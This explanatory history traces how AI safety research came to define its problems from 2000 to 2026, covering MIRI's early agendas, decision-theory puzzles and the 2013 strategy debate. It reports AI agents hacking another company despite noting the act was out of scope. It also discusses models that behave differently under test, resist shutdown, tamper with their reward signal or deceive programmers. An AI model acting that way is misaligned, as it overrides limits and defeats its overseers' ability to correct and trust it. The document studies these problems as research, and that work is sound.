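# How AI safety came to organise its research problems, 2000 to 2026

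## What it means for a field to agree on its problems

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes mathematical work on how a very capable future machine might reason, tests of whether a current chatbot will help someone make a weapon, and methods for training models to do what people ask of them. Organised work on it began around 2000, but for more than a decade researchers had no agreed list of problems to solve. A doctoral student in chemistry starts with such a list, along with textbooks, standard instruments and examiners who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Early AI safety lacked the list, and it also lacked the sense chemists share of which open questions deserve attention and what an answer would look like, which can take a field much longer to develop than a list.

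### The basic terms

The definition of AI safety given above is close to one that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They hold that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Stopping a medical chatbot from inventing drug doses would qualify, but making it answer faster would not. They propose this as the best definition to adopt, since they find no consensus in practice on what makes something an AI safety topic. Researchers still dispute how broadly to define the term.

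AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a recent failure, in which AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) from the company OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The evaluation organisation METR classed the episode as a misalignment incident. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing it, and then carried on. AI safety also includes preventing harm from systems that do what their users intend, such as one that helps a thief write a fraudulent email.

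Definitions of alignment vary more than this suggests. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as a propensity, the tendency of a model to use its capabilities in line with the intentions, values or norms of humans, who may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use the word for the activity of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and they warn that other authors' definitions are not equivalent to theirs. One can test a finished system for a propensity, whereas the activity is something engineers do while building it. Intentions and values can also conflict, as the fraudulent email shows. Großmann adds that if nobody fixes the intention before the system acts, almost any bad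 result can be called "unintended" afterwards, and the word no longer distinguishes misalignment from bad luck.

A research problem is a question or task definite enough for someone to work on. Within the broad aim of making AI safe, one such problem is scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work is too expensive or too hard for people to check directly. Researchers have proposed particular ways to approach it, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one of the best known, debate. An AI system answers a supervisor's question. A second system, often a copy of the first, challenges the answer, and the first defends it. The supervisor may be unable to judge the answer directly but can judge who won the debate, and uses that verdict to supervise the system. The proposal replaces a vague worry with the narrower question of whether the winner of such a debate tends to be right.

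A research agenda is a published set of problems with reasons for working on them. One example is the Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in connection with a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It covers only technical research on general-purpose systems, and so excludes policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. One of its problems is how to design tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. The reason given is that such a model might understate its harmful capabilities or conceal that it is misaligned.

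A taxonomy sorts problems into classes by a stated principle, such as cause or stage of development. Casper and colleagues sort much the same research in two ways. Their main text follows successive lines of defence: assessing the risk, building the system well, controlling it once it is in use, and preparing society for the failures that get through. A shorter guide for policymakers sorts by area of concern. In the main text, filtering dangerous material out of training data appears only under building the system. In the guide, it appears under biological and chemical security, child safety, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Both arrangements are reasonable, but the first suggests giving the work to a team of data specialists, while the second suggests dividing it among separate groups who each know a particular harm.

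A threat model is an account of how a particular harm would come about. Work on attacks against AI systems uses the term fairly strictly, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it as a specification of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, a person with little training in biology might download an open-weight model, retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, ask it for help in making a pathogen, and order the DNA from a commercial supplier. Each step gives researchers something to study, from safeguards that survive retraining to better screening of DNA orders. Researchers also write threat models without a human attacker, such as one in which a model behaves well whenever it detects a test and badly after release. A reader who finds a threat model implausible will see little point in the research problem it supports, so disagreements about research agendas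 often come from disagreements about threat models.

Four organisations figure in much of the early history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and it later turned to the safety problems such AI would pose (Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study threats from advanced AI and other large questions about humanity's prospects. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, funds safety research and brings researchers together. Open Philanthropy, a major funder now called Coefficient Giving, made AI safety one of its focus areas in 2016, according to the online *Timeline of AI safety*.

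### Kuhn's account of a young science

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of what a young field lacks. He called it a paradigm, meaning an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that draws researchers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to work on in the same way. A field without one is pre-paradigmatic. Its researchers do not yet share concepts, problems and methods, and they divide into schools. Kuhn's fullest example is electricity in the early eighteenth century. One group of experimenters took attraction and the generation of charge by friction as fundamental and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another thought attraction and repulsion equally basic. A third started from conduction, which the others could hardly explain, and pictured electricity as a fluid.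 Most of these experimenters read one another's work, yet their theories had only a family resemblance. Benjamin Franklin and his immediate successors then produced a theory that covered nearly all the known effects, so electricians could take the foundations of their subject for granted and study finer questions. Kuhn accepted that members of the early schools were scientists and made discoveries, but they had no common base to build on and spent much of their effort arguing with other schools. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* is one of several works that call AI safety pre-paradigmatic, though other researchers dispute that the label fits.

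### Three kinds of agreement

Kuhn came to the idea of a paradigm after a year among social scientists, where he was struck by their open disagreements about "the nature of legitimate scientific problems and methods". Problems and methods are separate matters, but in a mature science a single achievement settles much about both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm suggests new puzzles and ways of approaching them, and sets the standard for judging proposed solutions. Without such an achievement, researchers have to agree piece by piece, and some pieces are easier to agree on than others.

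Agreement on which problems belong on the list is the easiest kind to reach. Other contributors lose very little when an item is added, and anyone who thinks it unimportant can let it stand. Casper and colleagues sent their draft to all the participants, revised it over several rounds of comment, and designed the final text to bring together points of broad consensus. The result is good evidence of which problems a large and varied group will accept as worth studying, but much weaker evidence of what any of them would give up to study those problems.

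To agree on which problems matter most, researchers have to compare them, since a researcher who works on one problem is not working on another. Kuhn's model is less helpful here, because a paradigm selects problems that scientists can assume have solutions. Kuhn remarked that the really pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles in his sense. People in AI safety choose problems largely for the harm at stake. In this respect the field resembles medicine, which Kuhn exempted from part of his account because it exists to meet an outside social need.

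A ranking by harm depends on forecasts, and experts disagree about those. The more than 100 experts who guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* agreed on its core findings: the capabilities of general-purpose AI are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and current methods of managing risk are improving but insufficient. They disagreed about how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and how far present safeguards will prove adequate. Ranking the problems requires a view on all three, so experts who agree about the present can still rank them differently.

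The remaining kind is agreement on methods, and above all on what would count as solving a problem. Kuhn explained it with a jigsaw puzzle. A child who scatters a few chosen pieces on a plain background may make a better picture than the one on the box, but has not solved the puzzle. Solving it requires turning all the pieces plain side down and fitting them together without forcing. Kuhn thought laboratory science worked under similar rules. A physicist who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light must show from accepted optical theory that its readings are wavelengths, or colleagues may conclude that he has measured nothing. AI safety researchers have to settle comparable questions about their own results, such as whether a long run of good behaviour in tests shows that a model is safe or only that it did well in those tests.

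Researchers can agree on a field's problems and still disagree about how much effort each deserves. Suppose two researchers, Ines and Paul, each list the problems that AI safety ought to solve, and their lists are identical: supervising AI work that people cannot check, detecting models that behave differently under test, and keeping safeguards in place on models that anyone can download. A funder then offers them ten research posts to divide among these problems. Ines wants eight of the posts for supervision because she expects AI companies to hand most of their own research over to AI systems within three years. Paul doubts that forecast and wants eight for safeguards, since criminals already misuse downloadable models.

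The funder sides with Ines, and the two of them set up an experiment on debate. Judges with no expertise pick the right answer 60% of the time on their own and 85% of the time after watching two AI systems argue. Paul is delighted and thinks the method would be ready for use at 99%. Ines would not accept it even then, because the remaining errors might fall on the questions where a system gains most by misleading the judge, and a system could argue honestly throughout the trial and dishonestly later. She wants an argument that the honest side wins against the most skilful opponent possible. Repeating the experiment with more judges would not resolve their disagreement, because Ines does not think such results can settle whether the method is ready.

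A quarrel similar to their second is now going on over alignment itself. In 2026 MIRI argued that the only reasonable response to the danger of extinction is to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann objects that this treats alignment as something researchers can solve once and for all. He argues that human values conflict and change over time, partly under the influence of AI, so there is no single fixed target. Even with a fixed target, nobody could certify in general that a system meets it. Verifying simple properties of a common type of neural network is already NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known. For architectures that can carry out any computation, whether a system satisfies a given alignment property is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly in every case. Systems that are each aligned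 may also still do harm through their effects on one another and on human institutions. He concludes that safety is a continuing task.

The mathematical part of this case is the most precise, but its theorems concern only the worst case. Großmann grants that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The phrase "once and for all" is also his, and the sentence he quotes from MIRI leaves open what a solution would consist of. A reader could accept every theorem he cites and still endorse the call to stop, provided that "solved" meant something like the assurance that engineers demand of an aircraft. Großmann would keep alignment on the list because he regards it as an important form of risk control. He disagrees with MIRI about whether the general problem has a solution at all, and Kuhn's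 first requirement for a puzzle was that it have an assured solution.

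## Open problems without precise statements, 2000 to 2013

### Friendly AI in 2001 and 2004

For its first four years the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had one researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was the institute's first long statement of the problem. He used the term Friendly AI for systems that benefit people and do not harm them. The term covered every machine able to make plans in the real world, including machines far more intelligent than any human. He planned for bad conditions, as a bridge engineer allows for ten times the expected traffic. He assumed that the AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it might rewrite its own goals and hide its thoughts, and that its programmers might have made basic philosophical mistakes. These assumptions ruled out any safeguard that depended on the machine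 staying weak or ignorant.

Yudkowsky divided the task into content (getting a machine to make a particular decision correctly), acquisition (making it able to learn such decisions) and structure (making it want to learn them). He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, since the other two resembled ordinary work on giving machines skills and beliefs. A machine with the right structure would help its programmers find and fix their mistakes about content. He therefore saw little use in writing rules of conduct before anyone knew how to make a machine care about them.

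Yudkowsky had more trouble saying what "Friendly" meant. After several pages he wrote that he still had not answered the question. His usual summary, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", made sense only to a listener who was already human. Much later in the book he offered a tentative definition, which treats each person's preferences as a cloud in a space of possible outcomes and overlays everyone's clouds. Selfish preferences cancel out because they favour different people, while shared ones such as altruism build up, and the machine should aim for the dense centre. To use this definition, a programmer would have needed to know the dimensions of the space and how to measure a preference in it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained, in a message quoted in Yudkowsky's reply (2003), that the institute had failed to see how important politics would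 be in creating safe AI.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the definition and divided the problem differently, into three parts. The first was to keep a goal fixed while a machine rewrote itself, which Yudkowsky called relatively straightforward in theory. The second was to choose a good goal. The third and hardest was to design a framework for goals that would not lead an AI to wipe out humanity by accident. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

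Most of the essay is about choosing the goal. Yudkowsky imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. It is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request without helping him, because his volition, in Yudkowsky's term, is for box B. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do for humanity what a sensible friend would do for Fred, by working out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and acting where their answers agree.

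The essay does not explain how to compute this. The AI takes a description of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces his volition. Yudkowsky named three quantities that would govern the result, though he warned that all three were ad hoc: spread (how unpredictable the volition is), muddle (how much it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the present Fred). A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, but he gave no rule for deciding when. Two days after writing this part, he changed his mind about its purpose but left it in, with a note that the essay was already obsolete. When a reader questioned his wording a few weeks later, Yudkowsky (2004) agreed that it was confusing and said that the thing he was describing was confusing too.

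Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, later took a similar view of both texts in the institute's *2013 in Review*. He wrote that neither had described an open problem as well defined as those MIRI published in 2013, and that even the new ones needed more formal work.

### Muehlhauser's list

Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011. People who had come to think AI was dangerous often asked the staff what they should work on, and the institute had published no clear answer. Around the start of 2012, Muehlhauser posted online a list of open problems that began with three admissions.

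Muehlhauser began by admitting that many of the questions had no mathematical statement, and that finding one was part of the problem and could be very difficult. He took some hope from earlier cases in which one person had made a vague idea exact, as Claude Shannon did for information. He also thought it unclear which problems people had to solve themselves and which they could leave to a successful Friendly AI, or even whether Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition were coherent ideas. Perhaps researchers should aim instead for an oracle, a system that only answers questions. He could not say whether a capable researcher should work on controlling AI or on strategy, whether AI was more urgent than engineered pathogens, or whether it would be better to spend seven years raising money and recruiting people before doing much research. He called the list "very preliminary" and thought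 he had probably stated every problem on it poorly.

Muehlhauser sorted the problems into safe architectures, safe goals and strategy. One question about architectures was how an agent can keep the same goal when its understanding of the world changes. If programmers give a machine a goal about atoms, and the machine later adopts a physics in which atoms are not basic, its goal may no longer refer to anything definite. Another question was whether people could safely confine a superhuman AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had pointed out that a perfectly sealed system would be useless, because people could not even observe it. Muehlhauser asked whether partial confinement could keep a system both useful and safe.

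The problems about goals concerned how to base an AI's goals on human values. An AI of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind would need a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is. But experiments show that people's choices break the rules that any such function must obey, and economists had extracted utility functions only for narrow ranges of preferences. Muehlhauser also asked whose values the AI should consult and what counts as a human. The answers would matter less if everyone's values converged after enough reflection, but he thought it far from clear that they would.

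Under strategy, he asked which technologies to speed up. Whole brain emulation, which would copy a human brain into software, might supply researchers who could think about Friendly AI faster than anyone alive, but work on it might produce dangerous brain-like AI first. He also asked how to prevent an arms race between governments, how to attract funding and whether people can learn to reason better.

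These entries were of very different kinds. The question about changing pictures of the world might end in a theorem, whereas the question of whose values count is a dispute in moral philosophy, and fundraising is a practical matter. Newcomers could learn from the list what worried the institute, but a mathematician looking for something to prove would have found little outside the first group, and even there would first have had to state the problem precisely.

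### The 5-and-10 problem

One of the problems about architectures concerned timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal for how a rational agent should choose. Muehlhauser wrote that the theory still had bugs, such as the "5-and-10 problem", which he linked to but did not explain. In the comments, a reader pointed out that one description of it actually described a different problem, and supplied the correct one. In the correct version, an agent must choose between $5 and $10, and it knows that it always takes the larger sum. It starts by supposing that it will take the $5, concludes that $5 must be more than $10, and therefore takes the $5.

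The conclusion is absurd, but it is hard to say which step of the reasoning to forbid. To compare two options, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each one, including the one it will reject. People do this easily, but a program that knows its own code can sometimes prove what it is going to do. Supposing that it does something else then contradicts what it has proved, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

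Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI later treated a formal version in a survey of such difficulties, *Embedded Agency* (2019). In a simple form of it, the agent is a program that searches through mathematical proofs. It looks first for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x dollars, and if I take the $10 I get y dollars", where x is greater than y. If it finds one it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement, which we can call S:

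*If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing.*

Suppose S has a proof. A long enough search will find it, and the agent will take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. Hence if S is provable, S is true. This argument uses only the agent's code and the rules of the game, so the agent's own formal system can carry it out.

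Löb's theorem does the rest. As an article in Inference states it, if a system can prove "if A is provable, then A", it can prove A itself. In symbols, with T for the system and □A for "A is provable in T":

If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

Even a reliable system can prove "if A is provable, then A" only for sentences A that it can prove anyway. The system has just proved that statement for S, so it can prove S. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5. Everything it proved along the way was true, including that it gets nothing if it takes the $10, which is true only because the agent never takes the $10.

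In a later online discussion, a reader asked why the same argument would not lead the agent to take the $10. The answer was that it would, if the agent looked first for proofs in favour of the $10. The order of the search determines the agent's choice, not the amounts of money.

A contributor to another discussion, *Issue with the 5/10 problem*, objects that "I know that I'm a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim, so an agent that takes $5 over $10 has learned that it was mistaken about itself. This answers the problem well when it is stated in words, but not the formal version, in which the agent works out its behaviour from its code and needs no belief about its own character. One can still doubt that any real machine will choose its actions by searching for proofs about itself.

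### A document of open problems

In 2012 Muehlhauser proposed to remedy the vagueness with a technical document titled *Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that people persuaded of the danger often then asked what the technical research agenda was, and that the institute had not yet explained much of it. He planned for Yudkowsky to spend a month describing the problems in a series of online posts, which a fairly large team would then take several months to put into academic form. Muehlhauser estimated that the project would need two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other researchers.

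He wrote that much of the agenda should stay secret, for the reasons one might withhold the DNA of an artificial supervirus. He had argued in his earlier list that most work on safe architectures would also help someone build an unsafe AI, yet nobody could build a safe one without doing that work. One reader wrote of being uncomfortable with the secrecy. It also worked against the document's aim, since outsiders cannot judge how much a problem matters, or try to solve it, if they are not allowed to read it.

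Early in 2013 MIRI turned from outreach to technical research and began to write up problems one at a time. MIRI said in its review that it made about as much public progress on Friendly AI that year as in all previous years combined. It held five workshops for 35 researchers. Fifteen of them had doctorates, including nine in mathematics and four in computer science, and only three held university faculty posts. Writing was slow, and a single paper on what MIRI called tiling agents took about two months of researchers' time. Under the 2012 plan, Yudkowsky was to spend that long on the whole document.

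The tiling problem concerns an AI that builds its own successor. Suppose that the AI acts only when it can prove that an action is good, and that the successor will do the same from the same axioms. To approve the successor, the AI needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this, because the AI can prove "if this is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each successor in a long line would be weaker than the last. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. In 2004 Yudkowsky had thought it relatively straightforward, in theory, to keep a goal fixed through self-modification. By 2013, part of that task was one of the few problems MIRI had stated mathematically.

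### The first wide classification

In July 2013 MIRI released a survey that tried to organise the proposed solutions, written by Kaj Sotala, who had worked there, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. It later appeared in the journal *Physica Scripta* as Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. The survey was the field's first attempt at a broad classification and drew on more than 250 references. MIRI recommended it both as a guide for researchers and as an introduction for newcomers.

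Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals by where they would act. Societal proposals, which would change what people do, ranged from ignoring the issue to regulation to a complete ban on AGI. External constraints would restrict a system from the outside, for example by confining it. Internal constraints would make the system safe through its design. Sotala and Yampolskiy judged that many proposals had serious problems or would have little effect.

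The survey separated topics that Muehlhauser had grouped together. His category of safe architectures included both confining an AI and the mathematics of how an AI should decide, which the survey puts under external and internal constraints respectively. The survey also gave regulation its own category, which would have partly answered Hibbard's 2003 complaint. But it classified solutions, so two proposals in the same class might address quite different dangers, and a reader who wanted a problem to work on still had to infer it from the proposed solutions.

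### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 five people met to discuss whether MIRI was working on the right things. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended its approach. The others were Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two researchers at Stanford University, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Steinhardt drafted a summary of their disagreements, which MIRI (2014) later published. Yudkowsky felt that the draft expressed several of his views badly and rewrote his own side, and the group dropped a couple of points because it could not agree on the wording.

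In the edited transcript, which MIRI (2014) released with the summary, the participants disagreed strongly about whether designers must build safety in from the start. Yudkowsky doubted that one could approach an AI project 30 years later and hand over results that would make its system safe. He argued that engineers who start with a safe design can still use whatever method works in many places. If they start with whatever works, they may be able to reuse some parts, but they probably cannot add a safe overall design afterwards. Muehlhauser drew a comparison with autopilot software, whose architecture differs from that of a program written only to solve a problem efficiently. He expected the quickest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms".

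Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development they can add it. In his view, building it in from the start needs the least technical work but requires persuading far more people to design their systems that way. Amodei asked whether, if Google produced an excellent vision system by statistical learning and nobody could follow its inner workings, it would already be unsafe as part of a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to use it, provided it only formed beliefs and made no decisions. He worried about parts that choose actions, and most of all about parts that modify the system itself. This narrowed the dispute considerably, since he was no longer asking for rigour in every component.

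Karnofsky objected to working on the philosophical problems so early. He agreed that they were very hard, and for that reason wanted to wait for better AI tools. He said the right setting for the research was one where researchers could experiment on a real AI. Yudkowsky answered that AI might progress too fast to leave time for this, and that an AI able to help with such problems might itself be unsafe.

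They disagreed more sharply about statistical testing. Yudkowsky accepted that a statistical guarantee holds when every draw comes from the same barrel. If a thousand independent draws all succeeded, he would put the chance of the next one failing below one in a thousand. (Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with no opinion about the failure rate, gives 1 in 1,002.) But he thought that a superintelligent system would be drawing from a different barrel. An AI that makes people happy by making them smile can pass 10,000 tests, but once it can produce smiling faces directly, it will do that without making anyone happier.

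Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. Steinhardt said that the world changes all the time, so a system too brittle to cope would break down long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understood the world perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal. He argued that a system can notice and correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but that a wrong goal produces no such signal, because "reality doesn't bite back". Amodei suggested that safety and competence might still go together to some extent. Yudkowsky granted that a safe system has to work, but said that a system could work and still be dangerous.

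Self-modification added another difficulty. If an AI has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging its goal each time it rewrites itself, the goal has only about a 37% chance of being intact after a thousand rewrites. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something close to mathematical proof at the core of the system, where it changes itself. He thought formal logic was a poor fit for the outside world and did not expect anyone to prove theorems about it. Steinhardt thought that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, and that statistical methods could be robust without strong assumptions.

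Much of this depended on whether the important changes would come gradually. Steinhardt's argument is strong if they come one after another while people can still repair the system, but weak if many come at once when the system becomes far more capable. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters of slowly increasing size, which people could plot on a chart and learn from.

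Late in the argument they discussed transparency, meaning how well people would be able to see what goes on inside an AI. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate. Yudkowsky also said that neural networks had lost out to methods with clearer workings, and Steinhardt replied that neural networks were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right about the direction of the field, but the success of neural networks also made Yudkowsky's worry more pressing, since their inner workings are hard to read.

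In this conversation, reflection meant a system's ability to reason about itself and to change itself. Steinhardt began by saying he did not think it was widely recognised as an important problem in AI. Yudkowsky put humans at about 2 on a scale of reflectivity from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligent machine, so human experience was a poor guide to what such a machine might do to itself. Steinhardt called self-modification a useful way of looking at AI, but one of several.

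It then emerged that he had misunderstood why MIRI studied the Löbian obstacle. He had heard Yudkowsky say several times that it was not a big obstacle, and had taken this to mean that it was a small one. Yudkowsky meant that it might not be an obstacle at all, and thought it would probably prove irrelevant. It was one of MIRI's best-defined problems, and MIRI valued it because it was "crisp", definite enough for other people to work on. Its place among MIRI's publications is therefore little evidence of how much danger anyone saw in it.

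Stating another problem precisely proved hard, and Yudkowsky and Steinhardt spent much of the last part of the meeting working out what the question was. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that leaves its own shutdown button alone. Steinhardt proposed a program that reads a digit every thousand steps or so and stops if the digit is a one. Yudkowsky objected that this described the machine on which the AI runs. An AI that wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks will see that it can build a taller one if nobody switches it off, so it will block the button. He wanted an agent that reasons about consequences and still has no motive to do this. Steinhardt eventually said that he understood the problem but that it was too early to work on it, because one would first need a sound way to describe an AI as part of the world it acts on.

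They also disagreed about how to recruit academics. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, because good researchers can formalise a problem once they understand it. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky replied that he treasured such miracles but did not count on them, and that MIRI had to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before anyone else would take it up. Each had some evidence on his side. Muehlhauser reported at the end of the year that the researchers MIRI most wanted often complained that its work was not formal enough. They also complained that MIRI did not describe it clearly enough, which suggests that better prose would have helped too.

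In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that he would make the case by pointing to the harm that badly engineered systems cause and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones, and by arguing for finding ways to avoid unacceptable software errors (conversation summarised in MIRI, 2014). Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar piece, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", and that some people were not excited about the framing. Later that year MIRI published its own agenda, built around mathematical problems. Steinhardt and Amodei took the engineering approach in a 2016 paper with others.

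## The first published agendas, 2014 and 2015

### MIRI's technical agenda

In 2014 MIRI published the kind of document that Muehlhauser had proposed two years earlier. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, broke the subject into short statements, most of them headed "technical problem", and pointed readers to a longer paper on each. They wrote about machines more intelligent than people and called such a machine aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals.

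Soares and Fallenstein organised the agenda around three questions. How can programmers create an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it? How can they specify beneficial goals formally? And how can they make sure the agent helps them improve its design, given that early versions will contain mistakes? They thought the first question offered the most problems people could already work on, so four of their six topics belong to it.

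One of the four is realistic world-models, the study of how a machine can learn about a world that contains the machine. The standard theory of ideal learning, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, assumes that the learner is outside its environment and receives one bit of data at a time. A real computer is part of the world it studies, and no one had an equally exact theory for that case.

Decision theory includes difficulties like the 5-and-10 problem. Soares and Fallenstein used the example of a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The copies will choose alike, so each does better by cooperating. Standard causal reasoning recommends betrayal because it holds the opponent's move fixed while varying the player's own. A better theory would have to define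 what counts as a copy, since the opponent might run the same procedure in another programming language, or make the same choice only 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty is doubt about things that follow from what one already knows. For example, someone could know exactly how an elaborate arrangement of ramps and levers works and still be unsure which of two chutes it will drop a ball out of. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this doubt because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything its beliefs imply.

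The last reliability topic is Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind better than one's own. A machine that builds a more intelligent successor cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be more intelligent. The machine therefore needs a more general reason to trust its successor, and the Löbian obstacle blocks the most obvious one.

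Error-tolerant design assumes that programmers will make mistakes and want to correct them. Soares and Fallenstein called an agent corrigible if it reasons as if it may be dangerously flawed, and so does not resist correction. Their test case was a version of the shutdown button that Yudkowsky had described in 2013. The task is to find preferences that make an agent switch off when someone presses the button, but give it no motive to press the button itself or to keep anyone away from it. They did not think penalties for deception would work, because an agent could look for ways to mislead people that fell outside the penalty's definition of deception.

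The sixth topic, value specification, covers how a machine could learn what people want.

All this was remote from any machine that existed in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein defended their approach with an experiment from 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set a program to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks of the circuit board into a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a superintelligent machine would find much stranger ways to reach its goals, so its designers would need to understand why it should behave well and could not rely on tests alone.

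"Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" covers problems chosen by four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, so that people could make progress before any superintelligent machine existed. It had to be uncrowded, which ruled out program verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, because many people were already studying it, though it was considered crucial. It had to be focused, meaning useful for making systems aligned and not just for making them intelligent. It also had to be something people could not safely delegate to the AI systems that would come before a superintelligent one. Computer vision did not meet this last criterion, since almost any capable machine would have reasons of its own to see better. Error tolerance did, since it would be foolish to ask a machine with a motive to deceive its programmers to find a way of removing that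 motive.

These criteria helped a small institute find work that others would neglect. They do not measure how much of the danger each problem accounts for, so the resulting list does not rank the problems of AI safety as a whole. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that some people saw decision theory and logical uncertainty as general AI theory, which would fail the test of focus. They replied that progress on these topics might help with intelligent systems of every kind, but would make aligned ones markedly easier to design.

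### The diamond example

In a later essay on its approach, MIRI said it looked for such problems by asking what researchers would still fail to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". The essay's example is a programmer who has a computer the size of Jupiter, some robotic factories and a single goal, to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Diamond has an exact definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and the programmer need not care what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. MIRI argued that even with these simplifications, nobody would know how to write the program.

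Unlimited computing power would solve many other problems in principle. Suppose a box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A program could consider every possible model of the box up to some size, discard those that conflict with its observations, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answers they predict will score highest. It uses only the predicted scores, so it never needs to look inside a model. This works as long as the box is indestructible. If the program can reach the box and break it open, the highest-scoring plan is very likely to do that and set the score to the maximum.

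The diamond-maker must find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the bonds, because it has no box to score its work. It must also keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. Muehlhauser's list included this difficulty about changing pictures of the world, which Soares and Fallenstein called ontology identification.

MIRI drew encouragement from the history of computer chess, and hoped to do for aligned AI what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could play it perfectly by searching every line of play. No real computer could finish the search, but the idea gave programmers the concepts they needed, and 46 years later they had Deep Blue, which beat the world champion.

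Soares and Fallenstein granted that in many cases engineers had built the application before the theory existed, and MIRI remarked that researchers were extending the abilities of neural networks without a solid idea of why they worked so well. They argued that this order is too dangerous when a mistake could cost lives. That is a reason to want the theory first, but it does not show that working on MIRI's problems would lead to the right theory. MIRI itself acknowledged that it was controversial to claim that its question picks out problems whose solutions will help whatever form advanced AI takes.

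### The Puerto Rico conference and the priorities document

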